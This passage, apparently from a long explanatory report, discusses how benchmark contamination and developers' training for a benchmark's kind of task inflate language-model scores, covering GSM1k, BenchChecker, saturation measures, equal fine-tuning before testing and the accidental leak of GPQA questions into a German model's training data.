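The coding and chess results both leave open how much of the drop comes from added difficulty. The usual remedy is a difference in differences, which compares the suspect model's drop with the drop of people or models known not to have seen the original items:

excess drop = (suspect's original score − suspect's altered score) − (comparison's original score − comparison's altered score).

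With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Original items | Altered items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| Comparison model | 75% | 66% | 9 points |

The comparison model was never trained on the originals, so its 9-point drop estimates how much harder the changed problems are. The suspect model dropped 18 points, 9 more than the comparison model, so without its familiarity with the originals it would have scored about 81% on them instead of 90%. Castillo's regression on the animal drawings was based on the same idea.

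The estimate is also uncertain. If each score came from 200 independent items, the 95% margin of error on the excess drop would be about 12 points, so the 9-point excess could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 items, the margin would be about 5 points. Comparing each altered item directly with its original usually narrows the margin, because some items are hard in both forms.

The calculation assumes that, without exposure, the change would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. This is doubtful when one model is much stronger, because a score near 100% has less room to show a change in difficulty. If the comparison model falls from 50% to 35% and the suspect from 95% to 85%, the excess drop is 10 − 15 = −5 points, which would suggest no memorisation. An alternative is to assume that the change multiplies each model's odds of success by the same factor. The comparison model's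 odds fall from 1 to 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. Dividing the suspect's odds on the altered items, 0.85/0.15, by 0.54 gives expected odds of about 10.5 on the originals, or a score of about 91%. The suspect actually scored 95%, so on this assumption familiarity added about 4 points. Because the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, the best protection is to use a comparison model that scores about the same as the suspect on the altered items.

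Such a model can be hard to find. A model trained before the originals were published can't have seen them, but it is usually weaker and may handle any change badly for reasons unrelated to memory. A second model trained on the same data without the test items would be ideal, but normally only the developer could make one. For MaxxBench, the two models in the replication can't serve as controls for each other, because nobody knows whether either was trained on the original problems. Subtracting one model's drop in performance from the other's would cancel any effect of exposure that they share. An older model of similar strength, or a group of programmers working on both versions, would be a much more useful control.

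People aren't automatically a clean comparison either, because they may remember the original problems too. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) used reflection tests, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. (If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? Many people wrongly say first.) Some of these questions are widely seen, so the researchers asked participants which ones they already knew and separated the results by whether they had seen each question. They also included questions written for the study. If some of the comparison group's drop comes from remembering the originals, subtracting the whole drop underestimates the model's memorisation. In the first example above, if 4 of the comparison group's 9 points came from familiarity, the added difficulty would account for only 5 points and the suspect's excess drop would be 13.

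An excess drop can also come from narrow training. A model that practised on thousands of problems about selling all the leftover eggs might ignore the requirement about full boxes without ever having seen Janet's problem. Changing the numbers along with the requirement helps distinguish a recalled answer from a rigid routine. If the model still answers 18, it is probably recalling Janet's problem. If it applies the usual steps to the new numbers, it has learned a routine too rigidly, either from that problem or from others like it.

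A model that shows no excess drop may still have seen the originals. It may have been able to solve them anyway, or its training data may have also included altered versions. Newly written problems avoid some of these difficulties because they have no originals that the model could have memorised.

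## What do new, private and unsolved problems show?

Some tests use problems that were written after a model's training, never published, or not yet solved by anyone, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Each kind of test can be less secure than it looks, and none stops a developer from preparing a model for that kind of problem.

### A second copy of the same test

Much of this work follows the example of GSM1k, a test from 2024. Researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new word problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and kept the problems private. They matched the two tests on the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers, and checked that people found them about equally hard. A model whose GSM8K score came from skill at school arithmetic should therefore score about the same on both.

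Some models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The largest drops were about 8 percentage points, whereas chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points on tests of this length. The leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop further, which suggests that it was in their training data, but this probability accounted for only about a third of the variation in drops. Training on close imitations of GSM8K could explain some of the rest. Even models with large drops solved many of the new problems, so they had the skill, though less of it than their GSM8K scores implied.

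A replica rules out recall of its own items, but it can't show how widely a skill generalises because it copies the original's subject, format and difficulty. It also needs replacing once models get nearly everything right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that the time and cost of writing and verifying tasks make it hard for updates to keep pace with the models.

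### Tests with new problems every round

Competitions partly solve this problem, since their organisers write new questions anyway. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the result shocked mathematicians but did not convince them that AI would soon do important research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.

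First Proof, an exam run by mathematicians, is closer to research. Its second round required access and transparency from participating AI companies, and 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that four AI systems passed seven of the ten problems between them, so the best single system may have passed fewer. Even if one system had passed all seven, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 40% to 89%.

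An item's date guarantees novelty only if the tester knows when the model's training data end. Some developers don't publish a cutoff, and a published cutoff may mark only the end of pretraining, with post-training data collected later. A new item can also contain old material.

### New repositories, old code

RepoBench tests whether a model can complete code in a real software project, or repository. Its makers update it with recent repositories to reduce contamination. In one version, the repositories date from the last three months of 2023, and a typical task is to write the line where a file first uses code from another file.

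*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 580 of these repositories against three older models, CodeLlama-34B, DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and GPT-4o, whose stated cutoffs barely overlap with those months. It looks for snippets that recur within a repository and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the code before it. It gives the model the preceding code and counts a hit if the model produces the rare word. It then uses a binomial test to check whether there are more hits than expected for a repository the model has never seen.

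For example, suppose a model guesses such words 8% of the time in unfamiliar Python code. In 20 independent attempts, it would average 1.6 hits and get five or more only about 2% of the time. Five hits would therefore be good evidence that the model had seen the code. (The actual test also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.)

The test flagged 68 to 82 of the 580 repositories (12% to 14%), depending on the model. The paper rounds this to "approximately 15%". One flagged repository was new, but much of its code was older. It combined several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018.

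The threshold was a p-value of 0.05, so chance could account for up to about 29 flags per model even if none of the code was familiar, which leaves roughly 40 to 50. When Wu and colleagues validated the method on repositories created after a known training set was complete, it wrongly flagged between 0% and 30% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. Reused code caused about 90% of those errors. Wu and colleagues therefore count a flag caused by reused code as a false alarm in the validation but as a finding in RepoBench. Both descriptions are reasonable, because such a flag is wrong about whether the model trained on that repository but right about whether it trained on that code.

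The models reproduced the correct line up to 60% more often in flagged repositories than in the others. Some of this advantage may come from recall, but the comparison can't show how much of it does, because people tend to copy routine code, which is also easier to predict.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues apply their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. They treat a bug as contaminated if the model seems to have trained on the project and the human fix was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. Removing those bugs lowers the best result with GPT-4 (2023) from 22.4% to 12.9%, but the best result with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed (2025) only from 78.8% to 74.7%. They conclude that newer models generalise better.

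Part of each drop occurs because the remaining bugs include a larger share of hard ones. If each model kept its original success rate at every difficulty level, this change would lower both scores by about 2.5 points. That leaves drops of about 7 points for GPT-4 and 1.6 for Doubao-Seed, so the trend remains after the correction. But most of the remaining bugs are ones whose fixes someone later removed or rewrote, rather than newer bugs, and such code may be harder to repair for reasons that the difficulty labels don't reflect.

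### Do private tests last longer?

Keeping a test private should protect it from web crawlers, and one might expect private tests to stay useful for longer as a result. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined this for 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart, and measure this with

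R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference,

saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 if the top five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between first and fifth grows relative to the noise. The study counts a value of 0.7 or more as high. To limit the influence of very large tests, it calculates the standard error from the square root of the number of questions, so a 400-question test counts as having 20. If the best model scores 90% on that test and the fifth scores 85%, the index is about 0.8. The same scores on a 10,000-question test give about 0.3. The study's finding that larger tests are less saturated therefore results partly from the formula.

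Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation. Public and private benchmarks were similarly saturated, with no statistically meaningful difference, and the paper concludes that test makers should not rely on secrecy alone. That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count of saturated and unsaturated benchmarks would not have shown a significant difference at the 5% level. The study also set out to test whether public benchmarks saturate faster, but it used a single snapshot of leaderboard scores, so it can only compare how saturated the two groups are now.

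Even a larger study that found no difference would provide little evidence about leakage, because saturation measures the spread of the top scores, not their cause. Suppose five models all score 80% on a public test of 400 questions, which gives an index of 1. If the questions leak into one model's training data and its score rises to 95%, the index falls to about 0.1 and the test looks much less saturated. If the questions then leak to the other four models and they also reach 95%, the index returns to 1. Leakage can therefore lower or raise the index. Leakage into only one of several models is realistic, since ERNIE could recite most of OpenBookQA while three comparable models could recite none of it.

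Private tests can saturate without a leak. Models may acquire the skill being tested, or developers may train them on similar problems, as the ARC Prize Foundation believes happened with its early puzzles. Akhtar and colleagues favour a related explanation, that developers gradually optimise for a fixed format, but they say their analysis doesn't identify the cause. Privacy is also hard to maintain, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's servers and trusting the company not to train on them. Outsiders also can't check a private test for wrong answers or badly worded questions, because they can't read it.

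A better way to look for leakage is to compare one model's scores on public and private items from the same test, as was done with GSM8K and its private counterpart, GSM1k. Some newer benchmarks, including the coding test SWE-bench Pro, have both public and private parts.

### Problems that nobody had solved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had built with Claude over about 41 days. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spaced. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that the computer-checkable version runs to 17 million lines and that the maintainers of the checking tool certified it the day after the release. Claude can't have memorised the proof, because no earlier proof existed.

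On 6 October, OpenAI had also released AI-written papers on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe in *On mass-produced math*. One of the papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2, and the paper shows that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a thin part of the region where the zeros might lie, and that part narrows as the imaginary part grows.

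Most of the 372 results are general proofs. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%), so the release can't be dismissed as the product of searching many cases for one that breaks a rule. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) writes that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls frontier systems "superhuman" at finding such solutions.

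These results are the strongest available evidence against recall of answers. Their one weak point is that a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution, which the model may have read. In a well-known list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that some had been solved years earlier. This is a serious concern for obscure problems, but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because a valid proof of it would almost certainly have been noticed.

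A model that solves an unsolved problem may still be recalling a known method. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's release, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He recognised the trick, and two papers that use it, in the AI solutions to two problems he considers as far apart as problems can be. The model had presumably learned the trick from the literature, but it still had to see that the trick would help with both problems and make it work. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". Human mathematicians also reuse what they have read, so knowing the method is no reason to deny that the model generalised.

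It is harder to say how reliable the skill is. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's contributions to research mathematics up to July 2026 as an "existence proof", meaning that they show such results are possible but leave several questions open. Calculating a success rate also requires counting the failures. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model. The release includes 372 of them, or about 9%, and OpenAI counts 63% of those as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems posed. That rate is very high for major open problems, but it is still a minority of attempts. It is also often unclear how much of the work people did. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis together, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of its results.

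### Why the proofs don't settle the wider question

In Chollet's terms, an open problem is new to both the model and its developer, whereas a fresh island puzzle is new only to the model. But only the particular problem is new, since the developer knew that the model would face mathematics. The leading labs also invest heavily in mathematics. Anthropic employs research mathematicians, and OpenAI ran its model on thousands of open problems.

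Claude may have produced the Riemann proof through a broad ability to reason that works as well on contracts or medical diagnosis as on prime numbers, or through an extraordinary skill, gained from intensive training, that is largely confined to mathematics and similar subjects. We would expect success on hard new problems in mathematics under either explanation, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the proof barely changes the odds between them.

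Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can check a proof. During training, developers can reward attempts that pass the check. Afterwards, they can run many attempts and keep only the ones that pass. A model that fully solves 6% of the problems it tries is then very useful, because the checker picks out the successes. A law firm would have no such checker. If it received a hundred draft opinions and six were sound, lawyers would have to review all hundred unless the model could identify the sound ones. The same ability could therefore look far more impressive in mathematics than in law, even if it transferred perfectly.

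## Was the model trained for this kind of task?

Testing a model on new problems can't show whether its developer trained it for that kind of task, because training on similar problems also improves performance on new ones.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, coined the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark during training, without using its test items. The term is broader than benchmaxxing, because the practice need not target a single benchmark or be deliberate. Some developers, such as those of Qwen and Olmo 1.7, mixed instructions and example answers into the pretraining text. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared benchmark scores across different mixtures of pretraining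 data. This last method can favour whatever the benchmarks test even if nobody writes practice questions.

Outsiders usually can't see the training data, and nobody can remove training for a particular kind of task from a finished model. Retraining many models on the same data would be far too expensive. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead gave every model the same extra training for the task and checked whether the differences between the models remained.

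### Older and newer models at equal compute

The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It divides them into those trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention practices like the ones above around then. Moving the date by a few months made little difference. The main tests were MMLU and GSM8K.

Newer models might do better simply because their developers spent more on training them. The researchers therefore estimated each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, with a standard approximation:

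compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, for instance, took about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted a regression to the scores on each benchmark:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log compute − c) + θ × new + error.

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU's four-option questions and about zero on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number. c is the logarithm of the compute below which models do no better than guessing. Above that threshold, accuracy rises at the rate α. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. The error term covers whatever else makes one model's score differ from another's.

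Suppose the logarithms are to base 10 and, to use invented values, c is 22, α is 15 points and θ is 7 points. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should then score 25 + 15 = 40% on MMLU, and a newer model trained with the same compute should score 47%. The older model would need about three times as much compute to catch up.

The estimates of θ were about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Both were statistically significant, even after allowing for similarities between models from the same family. On the face of it, developers had become much better at turning compute into ability.

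The researchers then fine-tuned all the models, which means training them a little further on a small, specific dataset. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. They trained each model on the material three times. The newer models' lead then fell to about half a point on both tests and was no longer significant. Older models gained much more than newer ones, and some went from guessing to clearly better results. We would expect this if the newer models had already had plenty of similar training.

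### Recreating the gap

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this explanation by trying to reproduce the gap. They trained copies of older models on the practice material for one pass. The copies led the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. A slightly larger gap makes sense because every copy was trained on the practice material, while some of the newer models may not have been. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then removed the lead. So practice is enough to create a gap of this size, and fine-tuning can remove a gap known to come from practice. The check can't show that practice caused the original gap.

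In a second check, the researchers changed the format of the questions. ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, usually use a "cloze" format. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The newer models had essentially no lead in this format, but they led by 11 or 12 points on the same questions when the researchers listed the options as A to D and asked for a letter, as MMLU does.

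| Groups compared | Test | Lead before equal fine-tuning | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models | ARC-Challenge, lettered options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models | HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

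The reverse change worked too. Putting MMLU itself in the cloze format shrank the newer models' lead to less than a point. The newer models were apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions, but no more knowledgeable about MMLU's 57 subjects than older models with the same compute.

These results also count against contamination as the main cause of the newer models' lead. If those models had led because they remembered the test answers, practice on questions from other tests could not have given the older models the same advantage, and most of the lead should have remained.

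### Did the practice reveal a skill or teach it?

To conclude that training on the test task caused the lead, we have to assume that fine-tuning prepares all the models about equally and leaves their other differences unchanged. Equal preparation is plausible, since the newer models gained so little from the extra training. For GSM8K, though, it is doubtful that fine-tuning leaves the other differences unchanged.

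Suppose the newer models had learned more arithmetic because their pretraining text was cleaner, and nobody had benchmarks in mind. The older models might then have learned what they had missed from the 600,000 practice problems. In that case too, the newer models would lead by 19 points before fine-tuning and by almost nothing after it, so we can't tell from the GSM8K scores which account is right.

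This objection applies much less to the MMLU result. The practice questions came to about 30 million tokens, which is very little text for learning 57 subjects, and changing the format removed most of the lead without any training. The models also still differed after fine-tuning. On both benchmarks, accuracy still rose with compute, and it followed the regression line more closely than before.

Developers also made progress after 2023 that the result doesn't measure. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which took similar compute to train but has almost nine times as many parameters. A smaller model takes much less compute to run, and a comparison at equal training compute doesn't count that benefit.

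The method also has practical limits. It requires suitable practice material and access to a model's weights, or at least to a service that allows fine-tuning. In the first version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) warn that it would be hard to correct for training on proprietary data. If a company has a million expert-written tax problems and the evaluator can find only a thousand, fine-tuning every model on the thousand won't equalise their preparation.

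### Later tests

The models in that study are now old, and current models score highly on its two main benchmarks. But the researchers found the same problem on five further tests, including GPQA, and among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Two of the three researchers have since applied the idea much more widely. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned each of 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions. They then measured how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks.

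They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For two benchmarks, one takes every pair of models and checks whether both benchmarks put the same model ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, including the two mathematics benchmarks, where it went from 0.55 to 0.84. Desai and colleagues had found that benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently, and unequal preparation would explain some of that disagreement.

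Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that fine-tuning reveals an existing difference between models. They measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (τ = 0.78), so practice on the benchmark could not have created that ordering. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Agreement across such a wide range is weaker evidence that the adjusted rankings are reliable for two models of similar size, which is what most users have to choose between.

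*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) addresses the worry about teaching more directly, because its method supplies almost no correct answers. The model first practises on one problem with a known answer, which mainly shows it what a reply should look like. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without the answers. It attempts each question 32 times, and training reinforces the attempts that agree with its most common answer.

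The one known answer can be essential. Without it, a small Qwen model training on medical cases learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its replies, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with the majority.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions of it that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In the original papers, those versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After equal preparation, the difference almost disappeared. In a similar comparison, a version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.6% on the MATH-500 competition problems before preparation, and a variant trained with reinforcement learning scored 50.0%. After preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Because the first model needed only one known answer to reach 40.5%, it must already have had most of the necessary mathematics.

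This evidence has weaknesses too. Part of the narrowing came from a fall in the trained variant's score, perhaps because the original paper tested it under different conditions. Agreement among a model's answers can reinforce a remembered answer as easily as a reasoned one, so some of the improvement from practice may have come from memory of MATH problems. When the researchers trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, the results were nearly the same on both. This rules out overfitting to the practice questions, but the models could have seen either half in pretraining.

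One of the trained versions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model, kept its lead even with equal preparation. Some targeted training therefore seems to add ability that the base model can't match with a little practice.

Wang and Heckel also found that the choice of practice material matters a lot in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out to explain a GSM8K lead not much larger than that. Their much larger practice sets may have made their results more stable, but anyone who uses the method should try more than one dataset.

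These newer studies still use fairly small models from 2025 or earlier. The method would be harder to apply to the leading commercial models, because companies don't release their weights and some don't offer fine-tuning. Public base models from 2026, such as the four that Qin and colleagues checked for leaked items, would be more feasible to test. ERNIE was about four points ahead of the others even without the leaked items, and fine-tuning all four equally would help show how much of that lead came from better preparation.

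### Choosing pretraining data to match a test

All the studies above start with finished models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (July 2025) controls the training, so it can directly show the effect of targeted data. Its method selects ordinary web documents that resemble a benchmark's questions.

The researchers converted the questions and a sample of 10 million documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. For each question, they ranked the documents by similarity, and they kept each document's best rank across all the questions. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth and used it to score the entire collection. Finally, they trained models only on the highest-scoring 10% of the text.

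The researchers used questions from the benchmarks' training sets to select documents, and removed any that overlapped with the test sets. Selecting documents with the test questions instead gave almost the same average accuracy (62.4% against 62.3%). The benefit evidently came from text suited to the kind of task rather than from the particular test items.

They selected training data to match each of ten standard benchmarks, and then to match all ten together. For each selection, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens. The table shows the accuracy of five of these models on four of the benchmarks.

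| Data matched to | MMLU | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | **53.0%** | 25.3% | 50.8% | 69.7% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | **48.8%** | 50.4% | 65.7% |
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 15.6% | **61.5%** | 69.0% |
| WinoGrande | 27.7% | 21.7% | 59.8% | **72.2%** |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9% | 40.4% | 59.9% | 71.0% |

Each model in the full set came first, or tied for first, on the benchmark its data matched, but some did very poorly on others. The model with data matched to MMLU scored 53% on MMLU, while the one with data matched to HellaSwag scored 24 points lower, barely better than guessing. These models had the same size and the same amount of training, so the gap came from the choice of web pages alone. Someone who saw only the MMLU scores might well conclude that one developer had a much better method.

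Matching the data to all ten benchmarks avoided the worst of these losses, but smaller ones remained. The researchers compared larger runs, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with DCLM-Baseline, a widely used method of selecting good web text. The model trained on matched data scored higher on the ten target benchmarks (66.5% against 64.8%) but lower on 39 others (44.2% against 46.3%).

The second comparison isn't fully neutral either. DCLM-Baseline's developers chose their data selection method by testing candidates against benchmarks, and the 39 benchmarks come from their own evaluation suite. Some of DCLM-Baseline's advantage on them may therefore also reflect targeting. It is hard to find a data selection method that no benchmark has influenced.

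In smaller runs, models trained on matched data needed only 35% to 55% of the compute to reach the same accuracy on the ten benchmarks as models using the best existing methods. These savings are large enough to explain why developers target benchmarks. At equal compute, the targeted models would score higher, much like the θ that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated for newer models.

### Is it fair?

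Hardly anyone defends training on test items, but opinions differ on training for the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. A base model learns to continue text, but users want answers to questions, and much of a developer's work is closing that gap. If people want help with programming, it would be unreasonable to tell a company not to teach its model programming because a programming benchmark exists.

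Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban such training, and athletes everywhere came to see it as a good way to prepare. The researchers likewise think prohibiting training on the test task would be futile, and would rather have every model trained on it before the test.

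Other researchers treat training aimed at particular benchmarks as a form of cheating. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) models a leaderboard as an election in which each dataset votes on the models. It classes deliberately training on evaluation datasets as election manipulation, and calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. This practice is narrower than teaching a model to program, but many cases fall between the two, such as buying thousands of problems written in the style of one benchmark.

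The two camps disagree less about the consequences. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves show how misleading unadjusted comparisons can be. The Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, but after equal fine-tuning none of the three families was superior. The study also compared the best scores available at each level of compute. Models released after November 2023 raised these scores a great deal before the adjustment, but the improvement was five or six times smaller after it.

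Differences in training for the task can also make forecasts less reliable. On MMLU, older models did no better than guessing until they were trained with about 10²² operations, after which their scores climbed quickly. Researchers call such a sudden rise emergence, and it makes the abilities of larger models hard to predict from smaller ones. When the models first practised on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, the rise began at about a twentieth of that compute, and accuracy followed a much smoother trend. A forecaster looking at the original scores might have expected an abrupt jump in knowledge, although much of the jump came from the models becoming able to handle the format.

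Hardt, who worked on several of these papers, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), which quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page about his book, explains that statisticians advised locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet for everyone to use. By the usual rules this should have failed, yet the field made great progress with them.

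One proposed fix is to change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, which Hardt also worked on, models a leaderboard as a game in which the organiser first chooses how to test and the developers then decide how much to work on raising their scores. If the organiser tunes every model before testing it, a developer gains little from further preparation. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the game then has a single stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. Those conditions would be hard to meet if a developer had much better practice material than the organiser. LM-Harmony's *train-before-test* leaderboard already tunes every model before testing it.

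Targeted training can leave a benchmark useful for one purpose and ruin it for another. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to show developers whether a change is an improvement, and as a certificate of what a model can do.

Suppose an insurance company is choosing between two models. On a benchmark of questions about claims, model A scores 85% and model B 78%, but A's developer trained it heavily on such questions. After both models are given equal fine-tuning, A scores 86% and B 90%. The company should choose A if it wants to process ordinary claims with the model as it comes, since A's earlier training is part of what it is buying. If it plans to fine-tune the model on its own files, B is the better choice.

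Fine-tuned scores can also matter to people who don't plan to fine-tune a model themselves. On the medical test that Wang and Heckel used, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one small Gemma model from 22%, which is worse than guessing, to 42%. A regulator who relied on the first figure would badly underestimate what others could get the model to do.

Suppose the insurer wants to know how the models would handle a new kind of contract that neither developer had in mind. A's 85% reflects practice that won't necessarily help with the new contracts, and the fine-tuned scores depend on practice that the insurer may be unable to provide. So the insurer would have to test both models, without any special preparation, on work that their developers had not targeted.

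## How far do the gains from targeted training reach?

An insurer considering a model for a new kind of contract needs to know how far the gains from the developer's training extend. If the model was trained on the puzzle about Ada and Ben, the gains may stop at that puzzle (perhaps retold with pirates), or they may reach other items of the same benchmark (other island puzzles), a different benchmark of the same ability (seating-plan puzzles), or another domain (a contract clause).

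Shallow generalisation means gains that reach unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks.

### Test items in other words

A semantic duplicate is a training example that is worded differently from a test item but teaches what is needed to solve it. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to turn a list that contains other lists into one flat list. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, include a function that does this with different wording and code. Learning from that function would help a model with the task almost as much as seeing the test item itself.

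In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test item, they ranked the training texts by similarity of content and checked up to 100 of the closest matches in each of five datasets. A language model judged whether each match was a duplicate, and a stronger model reviewed the matches the first accepted.

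A search of a small sample of the pretraining data found duplicates for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The true figure for CodeForces is probably higher, since most of the data wasn't searched. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only that match would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

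The definition of a duplicate is broad, however. It includes training tasks that are more general than the test item, and the second judge counted a contest problem as duplicated if the training text gave significant insight into a major part of it. By that standard, an algorithms textbook would duplicate many contest problems. MBPP consists of beginners' exercises, so we should expect a large collection of Python code to contain some of them. The search shows that these test items were not really new to Olmo 3, but it doesn't show that the model's developers did anything wrong.

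Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published contamination filters, most of which search for shared text, on the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Low rates are partly expected, because the Olmo team had already run its own filter on the data. Even so, a clean result from such a filter rules out very little reworded material.

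The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since corrected this. The model's ZebraLogic score rose only from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, so training on exact copies of about half a test doesn't always raise the score much.

### The reworded GPQA questions

A case from July 2026 shows how easily reworded test items can enter training by accident. One dataset for Soofi S, an open German-English model built by a publicly funded German consortium, was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, has no training portion, but its publishers distribute the whole test as a single file with the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included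 the test questions.

Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclose in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that reworded GPQA questions, along with machine translations into German, entered the last part of pretraining. The developers didn't notice, and outsiders found the questions by reading the published dataset.

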